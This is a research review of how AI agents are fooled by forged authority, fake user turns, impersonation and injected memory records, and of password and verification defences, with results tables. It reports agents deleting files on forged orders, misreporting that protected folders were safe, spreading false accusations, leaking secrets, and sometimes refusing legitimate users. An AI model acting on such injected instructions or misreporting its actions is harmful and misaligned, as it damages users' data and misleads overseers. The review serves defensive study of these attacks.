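Edelman and colleagues tested this combination on AgentDojo's office tasks, using more than a hundred random pairs of tasks for each model. The second task in each pair was the attacker's. In the control condition, the real user asked for the first task and then the second. In the injection condition, the user asked only for the first, and the attacker's task arrived in a tool result, inside a forged conversation in which the user seemed to request it.

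| Model | Did the attacker's task for the real user | Did it for the forged user | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29% | 30% | 104% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 45% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50% | 48% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 62% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66% | 43% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 22% | 63% |

Some of AgentDojo's attack tasks are openly malicious, and models often refuse them no matter who asks. The control condition measures how often each model carries out the same tasks for its real user. Claude Opus 5 carried out fewer than a third of the injected tasks, but it carried out no more of them when its real user asked, so the low rate doesn't show that it resisted the forgery. (Its rate for the forged user was slightly over 100% of its rate for the real user, but the difference is within the margin of error.) Four of the six models carried out the forged user's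 requests at least 90% as often as the real user's.

The table doesn't include results for the same tasks injected without a disguise, so it shows how close a forged user comes to a real one, but not how much of the success is due to the forgery.

Refusals matter less in a second test, which the researchers built themselves. It drew the user's task and the attacker's task from the same pool of 24 tasks, including calendar entries, emails and bank transfers. Gemini 3.1 Pro did the attacker's task 72.5% of the time, and the other models did it more than 95% of the time.

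These figures assume that an attacker can put any text into a tool result and have it reach the model unchanged, although the tokenizer still broke up imitation markers. Many applications escape tool output, rewriting characters such as quotation marks and line breaks so that they no longer work as formatting. Under AgentDojo's default format, which does this, GPT-5.4 still carried out injected tasks 87% as often as the real user's, but the attack did not work on Claude Opus 5. Under another common format that also escapes output, the ratios were 83% for GPT-5.4 and 84% for Opus 5. The format of a tool's output can therefore determine whether a forgery works, but a format that protects one model may not protect another.

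The battalion's remarks field might be too short to hold a forged conversation, or its software might strip out unusual characters. An email or a shared document usually gives an attacker more room.

### When nobody is forging anything

Cues other than role also affect which honest instructions a model follows. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models harmless but contradictory instructions, such as two ways of formatting a name. They kept the wording fixed and varied only the order, the role and whether the instructions were in the same message.

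When two conflicting lines shared a message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either line followed the first. When each line had its own message, only 23% to 63% did. The researchers also compared an operator's policy in the real system or developer message with the same text at the start of a user message, where a line of plain text attributed it to the operator. In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, every model followed the policy less often when it was in the real system or developer message than when it was in the user message, by 6 to 49 percentage points.

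Models differ widely in how they respond to instructions in the system message. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between the system message and the user, and on the same conflicts placed inside a single user message. Moving an instruction to the system message made Gemma-4-31B 45 points more likely to follow it, but made two Llama models 26 and 29 points less likely to. Developers cannot assume that a privileged role has the intended effect without testing the model they use.

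### Does a sense of source decide the action?

These experiments show that models use cues that an attacker can forge. It is less clear how those cues affect a model's actions. Ye and colleagues argue that the model misidentifies the source of the text and then treats the text as if it came from there. The cues might instead make the model more obedient directly, without acting through any internal representation of who is speaking.

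The link between probe readings and attack success favors the first account. A test on 160 ordinary conflicts between system and user instructions also favors it. Ye and colleagues used the probes to predict when gpt-oss-20b would side with the user. Given one conflict that the user won and one that the user lost, the probes ranked them correctly 74% of the time, compared with 59% for a prediction based on length. But a phrase that raises the probe's reading might also increase obedience in some other way, and these experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

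Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, presented identical instructions to four open-weight models as system text, user text, retrieved documents or stored memories. Probes could tell these four roles apart with 97.5% to 100% accuracy, so the activations do contain information about the source. But accuracy was already near its maximum in the first layer, and it fell to chance when Leong removed the role markers and delimiters, which suggests that the probes were detecting the format. This is consistent with the tomato conversation, where probes still worked without labels because the speakers' styles differed. Leong's instructions had the same words in every role, so removing the format left nothing to tell them apart.

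Leong then looked for a more abstract sense of source in two of the models, using 2,160 prompts for each. The prompts kept the same role markers and instruction, and varied only a phrase attributing the instruction to the user or to a retrieved document. Half the phrases were in the first person and half in the third. Within each half, probes separated the two sources with at least 95% accuracy. But they separated two phrases that named the same source in different words just as well, and a probe trained on one half did no better than about chance on the other. Accuracy in the first layer also exceeded the limit at which Leong had decided beforehand to stop the analysis. The test therefore found no evidence of an abstract sense of source, but it did not show that models lack one.

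This objection applies less to the probes that Ye and colleagues used, because the words in the probes' training text were the same under every label. The researchers' interpretation still goes beyond the data. When a probe for the label "user" responds to unlabeled text in a user's style, the model may have a single internal feature that both the label and the style activate, or it may have two features that the probe cannot tell apart. The researchers acknowledge this limit in a footnote.

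Steering is a more direct test, in which researchers change a model's activations while keeping the text the same, and see whether the output changes. Leong took the direction that separates system text from stored memories and added it to the activations of seven models that were responding to an order to delete files. In 1,895 trials, the steering never stopped the output from mentioning the deletion tool.

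This result is weaker than it sounds. A model that switched from deleting the files to refusing, but named the tool in its refusal, would have counted as unchanged. To check that the method could affect behavior at all, Leong also tried a direction related to refusal. It had a clear effect on only two of the seven models, and even in those it mostly removed the usual phrases of refusal without producing compliance. In a stricter rerun on three models, tool calls again did not change, but the added direction altered the wording no more often than a random one did, so the intervention may have been too weak to show anything.

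At least one small model can be steered to follow the system message more often when it conflicts with the user's instruction. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues could predict from its activations which instruction it would follow, with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% from a description of the prompt. Steering along an average of four probe directions raised the share of coherent replies that followed the system message from 13% to 53%. Steering along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it to only 16%, so a direction that predicts the outcome well may control it poorly. These directions also represent which instruction the model will follow, not who wrote it, and the experiment covered only four conflicts about matters such as format and tense.

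To settle the dispute, researchers would have to change a model's internal sense of source, using a method known to work on that model, and see whether it then obeys the same text more or less often. The answer matters for defense because, if Ye and colleagues are right, a model that kept roles clearly separate internally would resist most of these forgeries. If cues affect obedience directly, a model might represent the source correctly and still carry out the order. Leong's behavioral tests give reason to take the second possibility seriously, because models also deleted files when a colleague who claimed no authority casually asked them to.

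## How often do false claims of authority work?

Published success rates for false claims of authority run from 0% to 100%. The rate depends mostly on the model, its other instructions and what the researchers counted as success. Claiming rank often adds little, and several recent models are less likely to obey an order that includes such a claim. Text that imitates a message from the user works much better.

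### A forged notice in an agent's memory

Leong tested false authority claims on models from six companies. A revision dated October 20, 2026 corrects the study's scoring and withdraws several conclusions, including one about models that identify a forged claim but still comply with it.

In the main experiment, the model acts as a file-management assistant with a tool that deletes files. Its system prompt tells it to consult its stored memory before acting and doesn't forbid deletion. The memory contains two records. One requires the files to be preserved. The other is forged and has a header claiming high authority, followed by an order to purge a named project folder. The attack succeeds if the model calls the deletion tool, which is simulated. For a baseline, Leong used the same purge order without the header.

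| Model | Deleted without the header | Deleted with the header |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 36% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Eight Anthropic models | 0% | 0% |

With the header, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted the files in all 150 trials, but the header's effect varied between models. Without it, GPT-4.1-mini never deleted the files, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still ignored the preservation record most of the time. Of the 45 models that returned usable results, 18 deleted the files in at least 98% of trials and 22 never did. One of those 22, a version of DeepSeek-R1, made no tool calls in either condition, so its zero is not evidence of resistance.

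Anthropic's models deleted nothing in more than 2,400 trials. Leong also tested two models with five increasing levels of claimed authority and got no deletions in 300 trials. Newer models generally resisted better than older ones from the same company, although GPT-5.4 deleted every time and the older GPT-5 never did.

Each model's 150 trials repeated a single attack text, so a score of 100% means that the model reliably obeys that text, not that it obeys false authority in general. The scores may also change over time. Leong reached the commercial models through a gateway and could not confirm which version answered. Under one fixed set of conditions, GPT-4.1 carried out the deletion in 16 of 74 trials on one server configuration and 1 of 126 on another, though both had the same model name.

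### Why the average can be 1%, 13% or 20%

Leong tested how much the wording mattered by trying 50 other forged orders ten times on each of 29 models. Half of the orders used conspicuous words of authority. The average success rate in the 14,294 valid trials depends heavily on what counts as a deletion.

The protected folder, "project", was inside a folder called "workspace". Before collecting any data, Leong decided to count a deletion only if the model's call named the project folder. But none of the 50 orders named a folder, so the models had to pick one, and they usually picked workspace. Deleting workspace would normally delete everything in it, yet the rule scored these trials as if the model had left the protected files alone.

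| What counts as success | Average of 29 models | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| A call that names the protected folder | 1.21% | 0.8% | 0% |
| A call on the protected folder or one that contains it | 12.9% | 80.0% | 41.4% |
| Any call to the deletion tool | 20.2% | 89.8% | 75.8% |

The 12.9% figure comes closest to measuring the harm that matters, because an agent that wipes the parent folder has failed to preserve the files. But Leong chose the rule that counts these deletions after seeing the data, and the simulated tool never specified what would happen to subfolders. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 6.6% to 20.1%, because a few models account for most of the deletions and eight of the 29 had none under this rule.

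The agent's reports could hide the damage. Leong had two language models judge 1,647 trials in which the agent had called for a parent folder to be deleted. According to both judges, the agent reported a broad deletion in 94% of these trials, and in 62% of them it reported a deletion but also said or implied that the protected folder was safe.

The rate was much lower in another experiment, which used 50 new orders written by GPT-5.1 and a system prompt that now allowed only reading and explicitly prohibited deletion. Across 7,500 trials with fifteen models, 132 (1.76%) ended in deletion. GPT-4.1-mini accounted for 120 of those, and twelve models never deleted anything.

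Both the orders and the policy had changed, so this result can't show which change lowered the rate. Leong varied them separately on five models, three of which rarely deleted in any condition. With the original order and no ban, o4-mini deleted in 96% of trials. The ban reduced this to 40.5%, and new wording reduced it to zero with or without the ban. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, new wording reduced the rate from 24% to 7%, while the ban reduced it to zero. The user's request also changed with the policy, so the ban may not account for the whole reduction. A clear prohibition in the system prompt therefore helps, but how much depends on the model.

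Some of the low rates may be due to the test's design. The conversations in the 1.76% experiment ended with a tool's output instead of a user message. In that arrangement, Gemini 3 Flash Preview carried out none of 50 deletions that it had full permission to make, but it carried out 26 when a user message came last. If a model won't delete files even when it should, researchers can't use its refusals to judge how well it resists forgery.

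### A request that claims no authority

The sweep compared a forged order with the same order without its header. In October, Leong ran a control that changes how the results should be interpreted. Ten models found a casual message in their memory from a colleague asking them to delete a folder. The colleague claimed no role or priority and mentioned that the folder held only old scratch files. Leong compared this with a set of new forged orders. In both tests, the prompt did not prohibit deleting the files, and no record contained an instruction to preserve them.

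| Model | Deletions after a forged order (of 150) | Deletions after a casual request (of 150) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 150 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 150 |
| o3 | 21 | 132 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 | 150 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 150 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 150 each | 150 each |

All ten models obeyed the casual request, and six obeyed it more often than the forged order. For those six, an overt claim of authority seems to have served as a warning. The other four would apparently act on almost anything they found in memory. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano even deleted files in more than half of trials after reading a maintenance note that contained no request.

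The comparison is imperfect because the casual message gave a reason, which the forged orders did not, and Leong ran the two tests three days apart. Deleting scratch files for a colleague is also not obviously a mistake when no rule forbids it. But the control shows that a high success rate for forged orders is not by itself evidence that models defer to rank.

A separate experiment on GPT-5.5 had similar results. The model never obeyed orders with conspicuous markers of authority. It obeyed a plain request with no claim of authority 84% of the time, a calm notice that mentioned routine approval 81% of the time, and an appeal to consensus every time. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, which resisted the other rewordings when tested separately, carried out the deletion in 69% of trials when the instruction was one item in a mundane task list.

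A claim of authority can matter a great deal when a rule forbids the action. In another of Leong's controls, the system prompt allowed only reading, the user asked for a deletion, and only the memory record varied. When the record falsely said that the agent's permissions had been temporarily raised, GPT-4.1-mini deleted in all 50 trials, GPT-5.1 in three and GPT-5.5 in none. When a record of the same length gave an operational reason for the deletion instead, none of the three models deleted anything.

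The convoy agent is in a similar position, because it may choose routes only from an approved list. An attacker could forge a remark that the new road is faster, which gives the agent a reason to leave the list, or that division has suspended the list, which gives it permission. Leong's result suggests that the second lie is more dangerous, at least for a model like GPT-4.1-mini.

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested the effect of claiming authority in an email. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails, with the two emails in each pair differing in a single clause. One version claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply, for example under company policy. The other made an ordinary request or said that an automatic reply would be fine. The user had asked the assistant only to read the emails. Llama-3.3-70B sent an unauthorized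 reply to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of those that did not. The model's main problem was that it replied to about half of the emails whether or not they claimed authority.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *LongPIBench*. They hid instructions in long documents and compared forged notices from an authority, such as a senior engineer or an IT administrator, with five simpler kinds of injection. On five small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the forged notices worked 70% to 83% of the time in email threads, while the best of the simpler attacks worked 25% to 48% of the time. In code review, the forged notices worked 87% to 91% of the time, and the best of the simpler attacks 34% to 57%.

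Authority may explain less of these results than it appears to. In Liu and colleagues' example, from a test on reviewing scientific papers, the notice names the conference organizers, but it also contains praise for the paper and an argument that the model's score should match the organizers' decision. The simpler attacks included no such reasons. Small models may also defer to rank more than large ones do.

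### Telling the model to look for forgeries

Leong also tried asking the models to inspect their context for fabricated authority claims before acting. In the first version of the study, GPT-4.1-mini apparently detected the forgery in 98.7% of trials but deleted the files in 99.3%. If that were right, the model would be carrying out orders it had identified as false, and better detection would not help.

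The revised version withdraws this finding. The original score came from searching the model's reply for ten phrases. Some of those phrases were also in the instruction, and the model repeated them when it reported finding nothing wrong. A reply that there was no sign of fabrication therefore counted as a detection.

On October 7, Leong reran the original script and kept the full replies. GPT-4.1-mini again deleted in all 150 trials, after examining the forged claim and accepting it as genuine. The phrase search again marked all 150 replies as detections, but the two language models that judged the replies never agreed that any reply had treated the claim as false.

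The instruction worked well on most of the other models. Deletions fell from 149 of 149 trials to none for GPT-5.4, from 150 to none for GPT-5.5, from 133 to none for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 120 to 14 for o3.

The wording of the instruction also mattered. In a separate run, a short instruction to report any fabricated claims reduced GPT-4.1-mini's deletions from 150 to 6. A longer instruction listed the kinds of claim to look for, asked whether they seemed authentic or fabricated, and told the model to proceed with the user's request. With that version, deletions returned to 150. When Leong added these elements in stages, deletions rose from 7 to 49, 80, 127 and 150. The neutral question and the permission to continue were apparently enough to make the check ineffective.

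Models rarely detect a forgery and obey it anyway. In that run, the ten models made 509 deletions after being told to check, and both judges saw doubt about the claim in only 25 of those replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 18 of the 25.

A model may voice suspicion without having detected anything. When Leong used the short instruction with a harmless maintenance note, the judges found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 cast doubt on it in all 150 trials, Claude Sonnet 5 in 101 and GPT-5.4 in 87. An agent this suspicious would stop many forged orders, but it might also hold up genuine ones. Its doubts are reasonable in one sense, because a model can correctly answer that it has no way to verify a bare claim of identity, as *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) points out.

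### Chief executives, experts and majorities

The idea that models defer to social rank comes partly from *Control Illusion*, in which Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as answering only in English and only in French. In one test, they put one instruction in the system message and the other in the user's message. In others, they put both in a single user message and attributed them to sources of different standing, such as a chief executive and an intern, a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or 90% of experts and a minority.

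The table gives the share of replies that followed the system message or the source with higher standing, counting only replies that satisfied exactly one of the two instructions.

| Model | System over user | Executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
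| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Every social label scored higher than the system message, and Geng and colleagues concluded that models had learned social hierarchies from their pretraining text. However, they also swapped the labels between the two instructions, so a model that ignored the labels would score 50%. The executive's title barely moved Qwen-7B from that baseline, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sided with the intern about twice as often as with the executive. Only the appeal to a majority moved all three models in the expected direction.

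The gap between the columns is therefore partly due to the weakness of the system message, which the user's message overrode in all three models. The user's message also contained the task, which may have given its instruction an advantage.

The paper appeared at a 2026 conference, but the three models date from 2024 or earlier, and the conflicts were all about formatting. It is therefore weak evidence about whether a current agent would move fuel trucks on an order supposedly from a general. The strong effect of the consensus framing may still hold for newer models, since it was also the framing that GPT-5.5 always obeyed in Leong's test.

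### Forging the user's own words

A model that rejects a stranger's claim of authority can still be deceived about what its own user said. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian showed this with an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models that never obeyed a forged notice in Leong's main experiment. The user had authorized only read-only tasks, but emails from the original set got the assistant to send an unauthorized reply 0.67% of the time.

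The researchers then let another model revise the emails. It could see the assistant's system prompt, and in each of three independent attempts it could write up to 15 versions, with feedback after each. This attack succeeded in 96.7% of cases, and the first email was enough in 61.4%. Most often, the successful email contained a fabricated earlier message in which the user gave permission.

In its written reasoning, the assistant flagged an original email as a prompt injection because the claim of permission came from the sender. After reading the revised email, it described the permission as something the user had "explicitly stated". The permission was false both times, but the second time the assistant attributed it to someone who had the right to give it.

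In another test, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian told the attacking model to use only arguments, such as the harm a delay would cause, and not to invent quotations or earlier agreements. These attacks rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The forged messages, by contrast, worked even on models they had not been written for. Without changes, the best of them deceived Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and GPT-5.4 in 63.3%.

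This reconciles Leong's zeros with the high rates that Edelman and colleagues found for forged users. Claude Opus 5 never obeyed the notice in Leong's sweep, but it carried out a forged user's tasks about as often as the real user's. Even with a grand header, a notice only contains a claim of authority, and recent models have become good at rejecting such claims. A convincing imitation of the user leads the model to treat the instructions as the user's own.

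A faked user request can also expose credentials. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes a test in which a user asked an assistant to deal with pending emails. One email contained a fake conversation in which the user asked the assistant to forward any Google verification codes. The assistant found a real code in the inbox and sent it to the attacker.

Success rates per attempt also make persistent attackers look weaker than they are. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analyzed a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions of any kind into 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if it also left no trace in the agent's final reply. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 0.5%, an attacker needs about 200 attempts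 per success, which is not many for someone who can automate them. Successes also accumulated at a roughly constant rate during the competition, so the attackers did not run out of ideas. An enemy writing to a military AI agent would have fewer chances to experiment, since each failure might alert somebody.

### Agents that obeyed impersonators

Researchers have also deceived agents running on live services. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents with email accounts and lasting memories talked to people on the chat platform Discord. One researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the two had already been talking, the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused to cooperate.

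The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent could not see the earlier conversation. There, the agent accepted the name as proof of identity. It deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and let the researcher change the agent's name and reassign administrative access. Several other researchers had tried to impersonate the owner and failed before anyone found this gap. The agent could have checked the account ID, which was reliable evidence of identity, but nothing made it do so every time.

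Another researcher later used the same disguise to report an invented emergency that included a false accusation. The agent emailed the accusation to its entire mailing list within minutes.

In a failed attack that resembles Leong's, a researcher in the same study sent an agent more than 14 variations of fake system commands and tags that claimed administrator status. The agent refused every time and replied that fake authority tags do not grant authority. An agent can evidently understand this principle and still trust a display name.

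A forged record worked too. A researcher persuaded an agent to help write community rules and keep a link to them in its memory. The researcher could still edit the rules, and later added a list of banned members and new rules disguised as holidays with their own customs. The agent followed them, trying to get other agents to shut down and removing people from the server. It also shared the rules with another agent without being asked.

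Sometimes an impersonator doesn't need to deceive the model. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the security company Manifold Security found a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks, but its software did not check that the click was real. Any other browser extension could fake a click and make the assistant read the user's email, documents and calendar. Better judgment in the model would not have fixed this, because the forgery took place in the software that passes the user's requests to the model.

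Agents can also catch impostors by comparing an order with other information. *ClawSafety* (2026) describes a test in which an agent received an email from its team's treasurer, the most trusted sender in the scenario, asking for a change to some settings. The agent compared the new values with five other files, which agreed with one another and contradicted the email, so it flagged the message as likely fraud. Requests that only added something to work already in progress were more likely to succeed.

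This check requires independent records that an attacker has not altered. It would also be awkward for the convoy agent, because a real order to change the route would contradict the existing plan, the fuel schedule and the approved list just as a forged one would.

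## Can a model verify a claim by questioning the sender?

The convoy agent cannot tell who wrote the line about the new route, but it could reply with a question that an officer in division operations should be able to answer and an intruder should not. This works only if the intruder has not learned the answer and the agent can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### Why an exact copy works as well as the original

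Suppose a receiver uses only the text of an order to decide whether to accept it. If an intruder sends an exact copy of a genuine order, the receiver has the same information as before, so it accepts the copy with the same probability. A receiver that accepts 95% of genuine orders with this wording also accepts 95% of the copies, and it cannot reject more copies without rejecting more genuine orders. A cleverer receiver has the same problem, and so does a human clerk who sees only the typed text.

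For a language model, *x* is the whole input, which can be the same whether an intruder or a division officer wrote the line about the route. Questioning the sender adds the questions and answers to *x*, but the argument still holds, because the two transcripts are identical if the intruder gives the answers the officer would have given.

Real forgeries usually differ a little from real orders, so a receiver can do better than chance. Maurer (2000), in *Authentication theory and hypothesis testing*, treated authentication as a statistical test in which the receiver decides whether a message is genuine or forged. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, used a standard formula for such tests. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest achievable error rate is

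*e* = ½(1 − *d*)

where *d* is the total variation distance between the two sources. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any set of messages. If forgers and officers write in exactly the same way, *d* is 0 and the best rule is wrong half the time. If they never produce the same message, *d* is 1 and a perfect rule exists.

Suppose the agent asks which bridge closed yesterday. A real officer answers correctly 95% of the time, and an intruder who has been reading the battalion's messages answers correctly 60% of the time. The difference, *d*, is 0.35, and even the best rule for telling them apart is wrong 32.5% of the time. More questions would help if the intruder had to guess each answer separately, but an intruder who has the document containing one answer probably has the others too.

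Pant and colleagues also argue that no model that processes trusted and untrusted text in the same way can guarantee a perfect separation between them. Their proof only works if the model's internal representations of the two kinds of text overlap. They certainly overlap before the first layer, where a word has the same vector whoever wrote it. In later layers the overlap is an assumption, and Edelman and colleagues constructed a two-layer network that seems to violate it. But even that network could not tell a false order from a real one in the same remarks field, because both have the same role.

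### What would make a difference

The receiver needs something that the intruder cannot copy, such as a shared secret. If division operations and the brigade share a key, a genuine order can include a code that depends on it. Lai (2009), in *Authentication Over Noisy Channels*, explains that a message must carry enough information about the key to convince the receiver, but that this leaves less of the key unknown to an eavesdropper. A spoken password is the extreme case because it reveals the whole secret.

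The agent could also use a separate channel, such as a query to division operations at an address from the brigade's own directory, and wait for confirmation. The intruder would then have to control that address as well as the supply request. Asking in the remarks field, or writing to an address given in the suspicious line, would not help.

Finally, the host, meaning the software around the model, could attach a trusted label. If it receives division's orders over a protected network, it can mark them as such in a place where message senders cannot write. The line in the remarks field would lack this label. But the label helps only if the model or another program acts on it, and models often give more weight to a message's style than to its label. Pant and colleagues therefore exempt systems in which a program outside the model decides which actions to allow.

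### A test that the model sets and marks itself

A model without a secret, a second channel or a trusted label can still make up questions to ask the sender. Abbas and Xu tested this in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*. They claimed to have helped develop each of five models, and asked whether it could verify this from the conversation alone. All five rejected the claim. The researchers then asked for ten questions that would distinguish an original developer from an ordinary user, answered them, and asked for a verdict.

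Claude refused to set a test because it had no way to check the answers. ChatGPT set one but said that good answers would show knowledge, not identity, and concluded that it could not verify the claim. Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 accepted the claimant as a developer. Qwen welcomed the claimant back to the team and offered to help with the codebase.

The claimant had no inside knowledge. The researchers had prepared the answers outside the conversation from public documentation and general engineering explanations. Mistral asked about an undisclosed dataset and private evaluation measures, but it had no record of the true answers to compare with the replies. It judged whether the replies sounded like a developer's, and a well-read impostor or another language model can easily write replies that do. Harder questions would not have helped, because the model would have been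 less likely to recognize a correct answer.

Here the same model wrote the questions, graded the answers and decided who the person was, whereas an ordinary identity check uses outside evidence, such as an employer's records or a bank's file. Abbas and Xu call the result conversational false authentication, which they distinguish from a real gain in privilege. When they asked Qwen and Mistral whether verified developers got extra access, both said no. Llama claimed that it could see hidden details of its own configuration, but refused to give out server names, keys and other secrets. Some of the details it claimed to see conflicted with the computer it was running on.

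The study is small, with one outcome per model, and each model asked its own questions and received different answers. It includes no comparison with deliberately wrong answers, so the tests may not have measured knowledge. The evidence about privileges from Qwen and Mistral consists of their statements about themselves, in chats where they had no tools to misuse. An agent could be more dangerous if its software saved the verdict. In the next session, a note in memory that the user is a verified developer would look like an established fact, although its only source would be the model's own quiz. Abbas and Xu describe this risk but did not test it.

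### A password in the prompt

A model can properly check a sender's answer if it already has the correct one. The simplest way to arrange this is to put a password in the system message and tell the model to obey only people who supply it.

Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Tensor Trust*, collected 126,808 attacks on this arrangement from an online game. Each player wrote instructions that made GPT-3.5 Turbo reply "access granted" to anyone who entered the player's secret code, and other players tried to break in. Some tried to get the model to reveal the code so they could enter it (extraction), and others tried to get it to say "access granted" without the code (hijacking).

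Hijacking works even if the password stays secret, because a model generates the words "access granted" in the same way as any other words, and everything the attacker has typed can influence them. Some players got in by typing a description of the correct code instead of the code itself.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is very old, and later models are much better at refusing unauthorized users. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025), Sam, Robey and colleagues wrote 500 scenarios in which a model had to reveal a fact only to people who gave a password. They also put the requests into a template that included pressure to obey and a claim that passwords did not apply. Every prompt included an example of the correct behavior.

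| Model | Refused without password | Answered with password | Refused without password, under pressure | Answered with password, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 83.4% | 100% | 37.8% |
| o3 | 100% | 90.2% | 100% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 94.8% | 40.4% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 95.4% | 97.8% | 96.0% |

Without pressure, these models almost never let an impostor in, but GPT-4o turned away about one legitimate user in six. In one case, the model refused a user who gave the right phrase but said they "believe" it was right. A check this erratic would be a serious problem for an officer trying to stop a convoy. Gemini 2.5 Flash often included the password in reasoning summaries that users could read. Sam and colleagues recommend having a separate tool check passwords, and perhaps keeping confidential information away from the model altogether.

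### How well do current models keep a secret?

The largest recent test, *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026), gave 363 models a random 16-character code and told them never to reveal it. An AI agent supervised by a researcher could try different methods and languages to get the code, and it obtained it from 296 models. Excluding 17 models that were unavailable or unsuitable for the test, the success rate was 86%.

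Most of these models revealed the code in response to simple requests. The most successful methods asked the model to translate or reword its instructions, and the model included the code with the rest of the text. Only one model first revealed the code in response to a false claim that the sender was conducting a compliance audit, but by then the researchers had removed the easier targets from the test.

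About a hundred conversations using forged system messages or an invented persona failed to get the full code from the last 50 or so models, which include Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and every GPT-6 model in the test. The best current models are therefore much harder to trick into reciting a password, although a better attack might still succeed. The prompt also gave no purpose for the code, and a model might guard it more carefully if told it was the key to a weapons store.

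Many deployed applications are weaker. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) found that over 80% of the commercial applications it tested leaked their system prompts. About 52% of those applications' developers had included instructions meant to prevent this. One travel planner's prompt contained a working key to a mapping service.

A model can also leak a secret that it refuses to state. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told eight models to protect a random number. All eight refused to reveal it when asked directly. The researchers also made harmless requests, such as for a list of numbers of the same length, and for each model they trained a separate program to guess the number from the replies.

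The researchers think the main cause is that a model avoids writing the number it is protecting. Suppose a model with a two-digit code produces 1,000 random numbers from 00 to 99. Each should appear about ten times, so if 47 never appears, it is probably the code. Real models don't choose numbers evenly, so the researchers needed a trained program to apply the same principle.

The program recovered every two-digit code from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It did worse on longer codes, recovering 82% of four-digit codes from Opus and 44% from Gemini. With eight digits, its best result was 41% of individual digits correct, compared with 10% by chance. It recovered nothing measurable from GPT-5.4 nano or Grok 4.1 Fast at four digits or more.

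Stronger warnings could make the number easier to guess. On Opus 4.6, the program did no better than chance when the instruction to protect the number was terse, but it got 64% of the digits right when the policy was long and emphatic. The wording made little difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which avoided the number whatever the instruction.

This attack requires the attacker to know the secret's length and which model is in use, practice on that model beforehand, and then read the target's replies. Someone who can exchange messages with the convoy agent might manage it, but access to the battalion's remarks field alone would not be enough. A long random password would resist this method much better than a four-digit code.

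Even if a model never leaked a password, an officer who typed it would put it into the conversation, and perhaps into logs, summaries and the agent's memory, where an intruder could find and reuse it. The military's challenge-and-reply procedure avoids this weakness because the right answer changes each time.

### When the word "unverified" disappears

An agent that cannot verify an order can at least say so when it passes the order on. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) tested what happens when that warning gets lost. The study used 40 actions that are acceptable only with authorization, such as giving a contractor access to a dashboard, and 16 harmless ones. Eleven models acted as monitors, deciding whether another agent could go ahead.

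Each monitor received every action in four versions. The first had no claim of authorization. The second had a planning agent's assertion that the action was authorized, marked "UNVERIFIED". The third had only a statement that the action was authorized, and the fourth added the word "VERIFIED". The table gives the average approval rate for the 40 risky actions in five of the monitors.

| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Bare claim | Marked verified |
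|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
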